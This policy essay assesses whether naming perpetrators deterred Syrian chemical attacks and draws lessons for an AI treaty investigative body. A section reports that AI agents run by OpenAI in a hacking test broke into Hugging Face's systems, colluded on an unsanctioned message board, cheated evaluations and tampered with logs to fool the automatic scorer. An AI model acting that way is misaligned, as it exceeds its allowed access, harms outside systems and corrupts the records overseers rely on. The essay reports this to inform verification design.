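The peak in attacks came from a single campaign. Schneider and Lütkefend link 58 chlorine attacks to the rebel offensive in Idlib province between March and June 2015. As the army lost ground, its helicopters bombed towns further and further behind the front. By June the rebels had taken nearly the whole province, and the reprisals were dying down. Russia began an air campaign at the end of September, which gave Assad's army far more conventional firepower.

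A fairer comparison leaves out the Idlib peak and sets the Mechanism's 27 months against the 17 months before March 2015. The rate of attacks was lower under the Mechanism by about half in SNHR's data and by about a third in GPPi's. On these figures, the Mechanism can be credited with at most that difference, and Russia's intervention could explain some or all of it.

### What happened after the first findings

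If the prospect of being named had restrained the government, an actual finding should have restrained it further. The Mechanism first blamed government forces in its report of 24 August 2016. GPPi lists 29 government attacks in the year or so before that date, when the Mechanism already existed, and 66 in the 15 months after it. Attacks in GPPi's top grade rose from 5 to 27.

The attack on Kafr Zita came five weeks after the finding. On 17 November 2016 the Security Council renewed the Mechanism for a second year. GPPi lists two chlorine attacks on Aleppo the next day and 14 more government chemical attacks on the city by 10 December. Al-Khatib examined 12 alleged chemical attacks in and around Aleppo that autumn. Local sources blamed the government for ten of them. For some of the 12, the only evidence was a short video from a hospital.

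Sarin attacks also resumed. GPPi lists three on 12 December 2016, the first since the Ghouta massacre of August 2013 apart from one low-confidence report in February 2015. Sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun followed in spring 2017.

Attacks became less frequent after 28 February 2017, when Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the Mechanism's work. They fell from nearly seven a month between the first finding and the veto to about three a month between the veto and the Mechanism's end. If the government had learned that a finding carried no penalty, attacks should have increased. The fighting explains the decline better, because the government was retaking Aleppo in late 2016 and that battle was over by the new year.

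One lull offers better evidence that attribution restrained the government. GPPi lists no government attack between 19 August and 15 November 2017, when the Mechanism was completing its work on Khan Shaykhun. SNHR's *The Syrian Regime Has Carried out 214 Chemical Attacks* records three attacks between 16 and 18 November, one of them only hours after a Russian veto. This timing is consistent with the government waiting for the investigators to leave. But the lull may have other causes. The Tiger Forces had spent that summer fighting Islamic State in central Syria, where reporting was poor, and were only then moving back towards the opposition-held north-west.

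Islamic State also kept using chemical weapons after it was named. The Mechanism blamed it for the mustard attack on Marea in the same August 2016 report, and three weeks later the group shelled Umm Hawsh with mustard. The United States had already punished the group without any formal finding. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence policy, US aircraft struck the group's chemical weapons programme in March 2016, using information from a captured member.

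### How rarely and how late the findings came

| Attack | Finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Mechanism, 26 October 2017 | Under 7 months |
| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Mechanism, 24 August 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Mechanism, October 2016 | 1 year 7 months |
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Mechanism, 24 August 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| Ltamenah, three attacks, 24–30 March 2017 | Team, 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
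| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Team, 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Team, 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kafr Zita, 1 October 2016 | Team, 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

These ten attacks make up less than 5 per cent of the 217 that SNHR blames on the government and 3 per cent of the 328 in GPPi's annex. The median wait for a finding was about three years.

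The UN Commission of Inquiry blamed the government for further attacks. Even if its work tripled the number of official findings, about six in seven attacks on SNHR's list would still have no such finding.

With N at about 5 per cent, even a certain and immediate punishment would have had to do the government more than 20 times as much harm as the good it got from an attack. If, for illustration, each year of delay halved the weight of a punishment, one imposed after three years would have had to be more than 170 times the gain. P was also far below 1, because Russia could block any measure proposed in the Security Council.

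Some Western governments had their own reasons not to press for punishment. According to The Century Foundation, an American think tank, some seemed to fear after Khan Shaykhun that a major clash would weaken the inspections Syria had accepted in 2013. Many apparently concluded that keeping flawed inspections going was the best they could do.

The average for N obscures a difference between large and small attacks, because both bodies chose cases partly by severity. Khan Shaykhun and Douma killed far more people than the usual chlorine attack, and investigators named the government as the perpetrator of both. A commander could expect an inquiry if he planned to kill dozens of people, but not if he planned to drop a chlorine cylinder on a village. Attribution should therefore have discouraged large attacks more than small ones.

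Douma does not fit that pattern well, since it came less than six months after the Khan Shaykhun finding. But the commander may not have expected so many deaths. Schneider and Lütkefend judge that crews could hardly aim chlorine cylinders, and most chlorine attacks killed few people or none. In Douma, one cylinder happened to burst on an occupied building. If the commander expected another minor attack, he would hardly have feared an inquiry.

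### The air strikes of 2017 and 2018

The United States punished the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack within three days by firing missiles at Sha'irat airbase. A week after the Douma attack, it joined Britain and France in striking a research centre and two storage sites. Arms Control Association's *What You Need to Know About Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* explains that the strikes were meant to deter Assad, not to destroy his chemical capability. It calls such one-off shows of force risky and ineffective.

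Schneider and Lütkefend disagreed, arguing in early 2019 that the strikes had restored deterrence because there had been no sarin attack since 2017 and no chlorine attack since 2018.

The claim is plausible for sarin. GPPi's annex lists no sarin attacks after Khan Shaykhun, though it lists the agent in some later attacks as unknown. If the sarin precursors that inspectors reportedly found in 2026 were still usable in 2017, the government had not simply run out of the means to make sarin.

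Both GPPi's and SNHR's datasets show, however, that the government went on using chlorine. GPPi lists 39 government chemical attacks between 22 April 2017 and the Douma attack a year later, nearly all of them with chlorine or an unknown agent. SNHR counts only 14 from Khan Shaykhun to Douma, about a third as many, partly because GPPi gave its lowest accepted grade to nearly half of its entries after November 2017. SNHR concluded in August 2018 that the strike on Sha'irat had not been enough to deter the government.

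The 2018 strikes may have had more effect. The United States, Britain and France then said publicly that they would respond immediately with military force to any chemical attack, including one with chlorine. Schneider and Lütkefend's map shows the government's helicopters moving to Khalkhalah airbase in the south between April and July 2018. The army retook the south that summer, and neither dataset's published list includes a chemical attack there.

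The calm ended slightly sooner than the 2019 study suggested. On 19 May 2019 government forces fired chlorine-filled rockets at rebel trenches near Kbanah, a village in the north-west. SNHR's *On the Day of Remembrance for all Victims of Chemical Warfare* (2023) records a single attack in Latakia province that year, which injured four fighters. Four months later the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, confirmed that chlorine had been used, but no air strikes followed.

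The last attack on record, at Kbanah, happened weeks before the Team started work and almost eleven months before its first report, so the Team's findings cannot have caused the decline up to that point. Over the next ten months the government captured Ltamenah and Saraqib, which it had earlier attacked with chemicals, and monitors recorded no further use. This is better evidence of restraint than the drop in attacks in 2015, because the army was fighting a major campaign against the same opponents.

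Several possible causes were present at the same time. The government had experienced two rounds of strikes, the OPCW had acquired the power to name it as a perpetrator, and the Team was looking for cases. Their effects would be hard to separate even with access to the army's internal papers.

### Other reasons for the decline

Rebel surrenders removed many of the usual targets. GPPi counts 123 chemical attacks in and around Damascus. The rebels in the last stronghold there agreed to surrender on 8 April 2018, the day after the Douma attack and six days before the allied strikes, so chemical attacks on the area would have stopped even without the strikes.

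The surrender also shows why the government valued chemical weapons. Rescue workers counted more than 23,000 munitions fired at Eastern Ghouta in that campaign and only 19 chlorine attacks, but survivors almost unanimously described a widespread fear of gas. A member of Douma's negotiating committee told Schneider and Lütkefend that the attack increased the pressure to surrender because of "the absence of any international deterrent".

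The air force had also worn out much of its fleet. By July 2018, only 10 to 15 of its 51 Mi-8/17 helicopters still worked, according to experts cited in the same study. But a handful had been enough for Eastern Ghouta, so the worn-out fleet is at most a partial explanation.

Russia had good reasons to restrain its ally, because it had guaranteed the 2013 deal and each exposed attack forced it to defend Assad in public. By August 2018 SNHR had counted 12 Russian vetoes on Syria, six of them concerning chemical weapons. If Moscow did press Damascus to stop, the findings may have helped by making Russia's support for Assad more embarrassing. However, Schneider and Lütkefend say that Russian advisers worked inside the Tiger Forces. Russian forces were also in Syria during the attacks on Aleppo, Khan Shaykhun and Douma, so either Russia did not press Assad very hard before 2018 or he did not listen.

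The switch from sarin to chlorine reduced the number of deaths. SNHR attributes 1,514 deaths to government chemical attacks, about three-quarters of them on the night of the Ghouta massacre. With fewer deaths, each chlorine attack was less likely to reach the international news. But the government adopted chlorine as its regular weapon in the spring of 2014, more than a year before the Security Council created the Mechanism. The threat of American strikes in 2013 and the removal of the declared stockpile explain the switch better than attribution does.

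### Why threats worked better on the stockpile

Scholars of coercion distinguish deterrence, which keeps a state from doing something, from compellence, which makes it do something. *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a book by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf, applies both ideas to the war. Quillen's review, *Syria's CW Challenge to the Nonproliferation Regime*, calls Syria's use of chemical weapons the most significant challenge to the non-proliferation system this century.

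In an article from Middlebury, where he teaches, Knopf points out that American threats failed to prevent chemical attacks in Syria but helped make Assad surrender weapons in 2013. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, since compellence is supposed to be harder than deterrence because a leader who gives in does so in public. The journal article *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* calls the surrender a partial success and argues that resolve and bombs alone do not make coercion work.

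Attribution may be part of the answer to Knopf's puzzle. Inspectors could check whether Assad was meeting the US demand to give up his stockpile by counting the tonnes leaving Latakia and reporting each missed deadline. But when the United States demanded that he stop using chemical weapons, he could break his promise and blame the rebels. A quick, trusted finding of who was responsible would have made that demand easier to enforce.

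The findings did not fill that gap. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 without waiting for a finding, and most of the states that wanted neutral proof were unable or unwilling to use force. At most, a finding could have won wider support for strikes that had already happened.

Assad also had a motive to keep using chemical weapons, because he was fighting to stay in power. During the Idlib offensive, he used scarce helicopter flights for chlorine attacks while his front lines collapsed. A government that valued the weapon that highly would have given it up only under a severe threat.

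### Hiding the evidence

A government that fears being named can attack less often, or it can keep using the weapon and make itself harder to identify. The Syrian government put considerable effort into avoiding identification. It refused entry to the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, withheld flight records and denied all allegations.

Syria also made accusations. On 26 October 2017, the day the Mechanism submitted its Khan Shaykhun report, the Syrian government told the OPCW that someone had fired toxic mortar shells at its soldiers in Hama province that summer. According to SNHR, the Fact-Finding Mission concluded in June 2023 that it had no reasonable grounds to say that anyone had used chemicals as weapons in those incidents. The shared date may be a coincidence, but the claim took up investigators' time for more than five years.

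The loss of the Douma cylinders, which someone moved without authorisation during the Team's investigation, did more damage. The government had an obvious interest in their disappearance, but this does not prove that it got rid of them on purpose. Laboratories could still test the Kafr Zita cylinder seven years after the OPCW received it, so the Team may have missed evidence that tests on the Douma cylinders would have produced.

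Some of the secrecy was not a response to attribution. The government left part of its stockpile out of its 2013 declaration, nearly two years before the Mechanism existed, and kept it hidden afterwards. Two-thirds of the chemical attacks with a known time took place in the dark, compared with only 24 per cent of helicopter flights, but night attacks were already usual at Kafr Zita in 2014. Cool, still night air also keeps gas close to the ground, so attackers had enough reason to prefer the night even if they were not trying to hide.

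Commanders seem to have worried little about being identified. From late 2016 they kept using the same finned cylinder, whose large, distinctive remains helped investigators link the attacks. Al-Khatib noticed the new design at the time and suggested that it might have replaced an older one after a suspected barrel bomb factory was destroyed. If the air force had feared attribution, it would have had good reason to vary its weapons or choose one that left less debris.

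### The best case for attribution

The strongest evidence that attribution changed Syrian conduct comes from the years after June 2018, when the OPCW gained the power to name attackers. Russia could no longer veto an investigation, so Assad had reason to expect a finding sooner or later. Monitors have recorded only one government attack since then, a small one on a remote front at Kbanah. It went unpunished, yet no more followed. This is slight further evidence for attribution, because an unpunished attack should have encouraged others if fear of air strikes was the only restraint.

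This is possible, but I think the strikes and the government's growing military advantage are likelier causes.

 The government had already felt the cost of a strike, whereas no one had yet lost anything because of a finding by the OPCW.

Attribution may have done more to uphold the ban on chemical weapons than to change Syrian behaviour. War on the Rocks warned that the longer Assad used chemical weapons without serious consequences, the weaker the restraints on other states would become. A ban can survive violations if other governments keep treating them as violations, which requires knowing who is responsible. The findings gave those governments an agreed basis for condemning Syria. Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons in the war, which suggests that it still saw open use as harmful to its interests.

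Naming Syria did not deter every other attacker, since the nerve agent attack in Salisbury came about four months after the Khan Shaykhun finding. It may have deterred others, but nobody can count the governments that considered chemical weapons and decided against them.

The findings may also help prosecutors, now that Assad has lost power and some of his officials have lost their protection. A nine-year delay does less harm to prosecutions, if the evidence survives and the suspects are alive. In 2016 a Syrian officer had little reason to fear a trial that depended on his government's collapse, but an officer elsewhere who has watched events since 2024 may judge the risk differently. So far, however, the first suspect in French custody faces charges over the August 2013 attacks, which neither the Mechanism nor the Team could investigate.

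## What the Syrian record suggests for an AI treaty body

No international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) gives any organisation the job of finding out who has broken it. Governments have also not agreed on limits for the most advanced AI systems, so an investigator would have little to enforce. At the end of 2026, the closest equivalent to such a body is a planned line of communication between the United States and China.

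### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended the follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 and said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. That November the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency line returned in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to break into computer systems.

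In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

There has been little visible progress since. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

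Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that a second round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* still described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

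For the planned US-China AI incident channel to work, each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. One likely trigger, he says, is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in either country.

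A government has good reason to report an accident like that, because the other side might otherwise mistake it for an attack, but no reason to report that it deliberately broke its own promises. Syria's 2013 declaration of its chemical weapons also relied on the government to report honestly on itself, and inspectors later found munitions that it had left out.

### What treaty proposals take from the Convention

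Researchers have gone much further than governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably lead to human extinction. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a new model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Members could not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model and would need approval to use more than 10^22.

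The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Its dispute procedure borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention's articles on consultation, penalties and disputes, but sets deadlines in hours and days.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the Convention and the OPCW as a model for AI, and argues that the OPCW's approach works even where producers can easily conceal what they make. Syria is a strong counterexample. From 2014, inspectors had doubts about Syria's declaration, but they could not visit most of the suspected sites until the government fell a decade later.

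In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examine the Syrian case alongside nuclear, biological and export-control agreements, and conclude that relying on outside bodies for enforcement can lead to deadlock. Their claim that the OPCW can only report violations to the Security Council is too strong, since the OPCW itself suspended Syria's vote and recommended export controls. But they are right to ask what a future AI institution may do alone, and how far it must depend on the Security Council or on individual members.

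Most technical work on verifying AI agreements stops at detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to detect secret violations and explicitly excludes enforcement. This is reasonable for a technical report, but in Syria the worst difficulties came after inspectors had evidence, when the suspect denied the accusation and a powerful ally backed the denial.

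The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the United States and Russia accuse each other of breaking it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes these accusations and one case in which Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted to a violation. An AI treaty without an attribution body would probably lead to similar accusations, and governments would believe whichever intelligence service they already trusted.

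### Starting an inquiry

Nobody had the authority to name attackers in Syria until August 2015, more than two and a half years after the first reported attack. The Mechanism then lasted only as long as Russia let it. The Team has survived, but its opponents could argue that the Convention never provided for it.

The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid these problems by establishing a permanent investigative body in the treaty, with a budget that states do not have to fight over separately. This lesson applies to AI almost unchanged, because it depends on how states vote and hardly at all on the weapon. The body has to be established before anyone is under suspicion, because a government that would accept it then may refuse once an ally is a suspect.

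Knowing when to open an investigation would be a harder problem for an AI treaty body. After a chemical attack, victims go to hospital and neighbours film the crater, but a banned training run may hurt nobody while it lasts, and the building looks like any other data centre. In that respect it resembles Syria's hidden stockpile more than its chlorine attacks.

Governments have often learned of hidden programmes from people rather than instruments. Wasil and colleagues write that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people and stayed secret until a scientist defected in 1989. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. An AI investigator should therefore be able to open a case based on an employee's report, and the treaty should protect that employee. In Syria, investigators were limited to incidents that another team had already confirmed,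 and the same limit in an AI treaty would exclude many of the most important cases.

The treaty would also have to settle who can ask for an inquiry. For attacks outside Syria, the OPCW has to wait for a request from the state where the attack took place. An AI operation may have its operator in one country, rented computers in another and victims in a third. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the United States restricted the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, so operators using machines in other countries are already a practical concern. Any member that can plausibly claim harm should be able to start an inquiry, and so should the investigators.

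### Access and evidence

When Syria shut the Team out, its investigators could still use flight spotters' reports, residents' videos and remnants of the weapons. Investigators outside a locked data centre would have much less evidence. Satellite images could show the building and its cooling equipment, and electricity records could suggest how heavily the computers were being used. Neither would reveal whether the chips were training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

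Most of the remaining evidence would be logs, or records of computer activity, which the developer would normally hold. The Douma cylinders disappeared only after someone had moved them, but an engineer can delete a log without leaving their desk, or a company can let it expire under an ordinary storage policy.

The duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to apply before anyone suspected a breach. Operators of large sites could keep their logs for a fixed number of years and regularly send the treaty body a hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Investigators could then detect later tampering without having held the company's secrets in the meantime. But a matching hash would not prove that the log was accurate to begin with.

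Other checks might give an investigator some evidence beyond the suspect's own account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers network taps, sensors that estimate how much computing a site is doing, and partial re-execution, in which a verifier repeats a sample of the recorded computation and checks whether the result matches. The Team needed evidence of that kind when it doubted the flight records from Hama airbase.

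An AI treaty that gives inspectors access also needs a rule for parties that refuse it. The Team drew no conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate, which was fair but meant that Syria faced no consequences for refusing. An AI treaty could make obstruction a separate breach with its own penalty, which would apply without anyone having to infer what the suspect was hiding.

The Convention already contains a useful voting rule that makes it hard for a suspected state's allies to block an inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can begin a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, the suspected state may not refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop it.

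Governments would object that inspectors might steal or leak commercial and military secrets. The objection is serious for AI because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues concede that verifying compliance with their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information. Governments would probably insist on strict limits on what inspectors may copy before letting them in.

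Copied weights also make it harder to identify the culprit. Investigators might work out which company trained a model used in an attack without learning who ran it, just as chemists traced the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's stockpile but not to a pilot. Theft would be a much more plausible explanation for how an attacker got the weights than it was for the sarin, and if the developer had published them, a huge number of people could have used them.

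### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 22 July, the American developer OpenAI had publicly said that it had been running the agents in a test of hacking ability, whereas the quickest finding on Syria took almost seven months.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at the company's premises. Two of the three came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. They could study what the agents had written to each other on an unsanctioned message board, while no investigator in Syria had comparable evidence of a helicopter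 crew's thinking.

So logs can make attribution much faster than it was in Syria if the organisation holding them wants to find the answer, but that is a big condition. This case was also easier because OpenAI had already accepted that the agents were its own. The outsiders studied how and why the agents had acted, and did not have to prove who was responsible for them in the face of a denial.

The company also controlled much of the inquiry. It could redact the report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's services. They relied partly on AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".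 A treaty body investigating a hostile developer would need its own tools, because it could not safely use the developer's.

Greenblatt (2026) says in a short summary of the investigation that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the test's automatic scorer. Investigators in Syria had to consider whether people had planted or moved evidence, but an AI system under investigation may alter the evidence without its operator's knowledge. This is another reason to keep copies of the logs where neither the developer nor its agents can reach them.

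METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If companies did this routinely, a future treaty body would have records to start from and people who knew how to read them. But the developer that most needed investigating would not cooperate voluntarily.

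### From a finding to a decision

An AI treaty should adopt the OPCW's separation between investigators, who establish the facts, and member states, which decide how to respond. Engineers can judge whether a site exceeded a limit, but choosing a penalty involves trade, alliances and the risk of conflict. Member states should have no vote on whether investigators can publish their findings. Otherwise the suspect's allies would again have a reason to attack the inquiry just before it reported.

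Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, with others joining later. They argue that having few members would make the treaty easier to adapt, and that the arrangement reflects where most advanced AI development happens. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. But while the Council had only two members, no majority could rule against either country unless that country voted against itself. Russia could protect Syria because it sat on the Security Council, whereas under this treaty the accused country could itself sit on the Executive Council.

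A broad conference in which nobody has a veto would avoid this, as the OPCW's 2018 vote did. But the leading AI powers might refuse to join. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the leading countries permanent seats or extra decision-making power. Such privileges could cover technical limits and the budget without letting those countries stop an inquiry or suppress a report. Washington or Beijing might still reject this arrangement.

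Private ownership would also make it harder to attribute a breach to a government. In Syria, investigators could often trace an attack to the government because it came from a helicopter, and no rebel group was known to have flown one. Companies run many of the largest data centres, so proof that a site broke the rules would not show whether its government had ordered the breach, tolerated it or known nothing about it. A treaty could reduce the problem by making each member responsible for every large computing site on its territory. Investigators would then need to prove only where the breach had happened, and could leave until later the question of who had ordered it. This rule would help little if someone ran stolen model weights on rented computers in several countries.

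### Penalties that arrive in time

The OPCW imposed its first formal penalty on Syria four years after the Ltamenah attacks. It suspended Syria's vote, which made little practical difference. Agreeing on penalties in advance would remove one source of delay. For example, a treaty could provide that a member that refuses inspectors automatically loses access to imported AI chips until it lets them in.

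Chips offer more leverage than chlorine did, because almost anyone can buy chlorine. Scher and colleagues describe a concentrated supply chain for AI chips and want to track every new one. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China as part of the competition between them. A country that cannot buy the best chips has less to lose from a ban, and would have even less to lose if it learned to make its own. It may also see the treaty as another way to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" view American proposals to limit technology as a trap.

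Automatic penalties can also punish the innocent. A treaty could limit this risk by attaching reversible measures, such as a pause in chip deliveries, to a quick preliminary finding and holding harsher ones until after a full investigation. Investigators would need deadlines for both, since the typical wait in Syria was three years.

Yet even a fast penalty comes after the breach. Naming violators deters them only if they expect the punishment to outweigh the gain. A government that believed a more powerful model would give it a lasting military lead might accept almost any penalty. If the model then caused a catastrophe, naming the culprit would not help the victims. The Syrian government carried out hundreds of small attacks, so a finding about one could in principle have prevented the next, but the first serious breach of an AI treaty might cause the catastrophe that the treaty was meant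 to prevent.

### A hypothetical breach by a protected state

Suppose a country, A, has joined a treaty that bans training AI models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Its close ally, B, is a permanent member of the Security Council. A secretly trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre with 2,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that, the site performs 8 × 10^17 operations a second. The training run passes the limit in about two weeks and finishes in 72 days.

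On day 20 an employee warns foreign officials. The table compares how the case would proceed under two systems, one that needs the Security Council's approval and one with a permanent investigator and a conference in which no state has a veto. The dates are invented and favorable to the investigators.

| Day | Security Council model | Conference model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Council members start negotiating an inquiry | Investigators order A to preserve its logs and demand access |
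| 24 | Negotiations continue | A refuses, which is itself a breach, and chip exports to A stop |
| 35 | B vetoes the inquiry | Investigators interview the employee and study power use and chip sales |
| 50 | Other governments publish intelligence, which A calls fabricated | Investigators report reasonable grounds to believe that A broke the limit |
| 72 | A finishes the model | A finishes the model |
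| 80 | B vetoes sanctions | Two-thirds of the members voting suspend A's rights and recommend wider trade measures |

In the Security Council, B could instead support the inquiry, as Russia did in 2015, but insist on a short mandate and refuse to renew it when the investigators were about to report. A would gain the same amount of time, and B would look more cooperative.

The Conference model does better because it produces a finding that other governments did not write. Those governments could use it to justify sanctions, and B would have to defend its ally against a public report. Without the logs, the investigators would still have a weaker case. They could show that a large site had run at full power for weeks, but they might have to rely on one employee's claim that it was training a banned model.

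Neither approach stops the training run. A already has its chips, which keep working after exports stop, and B can send replacements. Once A has the finished model, it can copy the weights to B, and no later penalty can reliably undo that. The Conference would mainly affect A's next project and other countries' decisions about whether to try the same thing.

### Monitoring while the computers are running

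The aim of real-time monitoring would be to catch A before day 14. Inspectors or devices would watch registered data centres continuously and raise an alarm when a site appeared to exceed the limit. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, the START I treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep inspectors around the clock at certain of each other's facilities to check every vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

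The benefit could be large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the goal of making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. In the hypothetical, that would turn 72 days into almost 20 years. Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A government would have time to notice the operation and a better chance of stopping it before the model was trained.

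Monitoring costs much more than an investigator who acts only when something goes wrong. It would also expose every participating company, including those that obey the rules. Some of the technology does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. New START, the later nuclear treaty, dropped the permanent inspectors at missile factories, perhaps because of the expense and because the two sides trusted each other more. Political agreement may take longer than the engineering. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

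Monitors also would not see what happened at an unregistered site. Cameras at every site that Assad's government declared would have revealed little about the many it left out. Limits on computing power also become less useful as researchers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, but research would be much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

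Alarms would still need investigation. Inspectors watching 1,000 sites would face an average of ten false alarms a day if each site produced one every 100 days. An operator might blame a faulty sensor, an authorised test or a hacker, and the operator would sometimes be right. At a registered site, investigators would at least know who ran the computers. Their task would be harder with a hidden data centre, a stolen model or an attack over the internet, and an attribution body would be most useful in these cases.

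Monitoring and attribution therefore complement each other. Monitoring offers the better chance of preventing a banned training run, and its records would give investigators evidence that the suspect had not selected. The prospect of an investigation would make it riskier to switch off a sensor or move chips to an unregistered site. If governments could afford only one at first, an attribution body would be cheaper and quicker to create. But it would be a poor substitute for monitoring if a single breach could cause irreversible harm.

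If one organisation both monitors a country and investigates suspected violations, it may be reluctant to accuse a government whose cooperation it needs. The OPCW faced this risk in 2014, when it needed Syria's cooperation to remove the declared stockpile. An AI inspectorate that depended on daily access to a country's data centres would face it too. Separate investigators with their own leadership and an automatic right to the monitors' records would be less exposed to this pressure. The OPCW put both jobs in one office in 2025, but only once Syria had a government that wanted the inspectors there.
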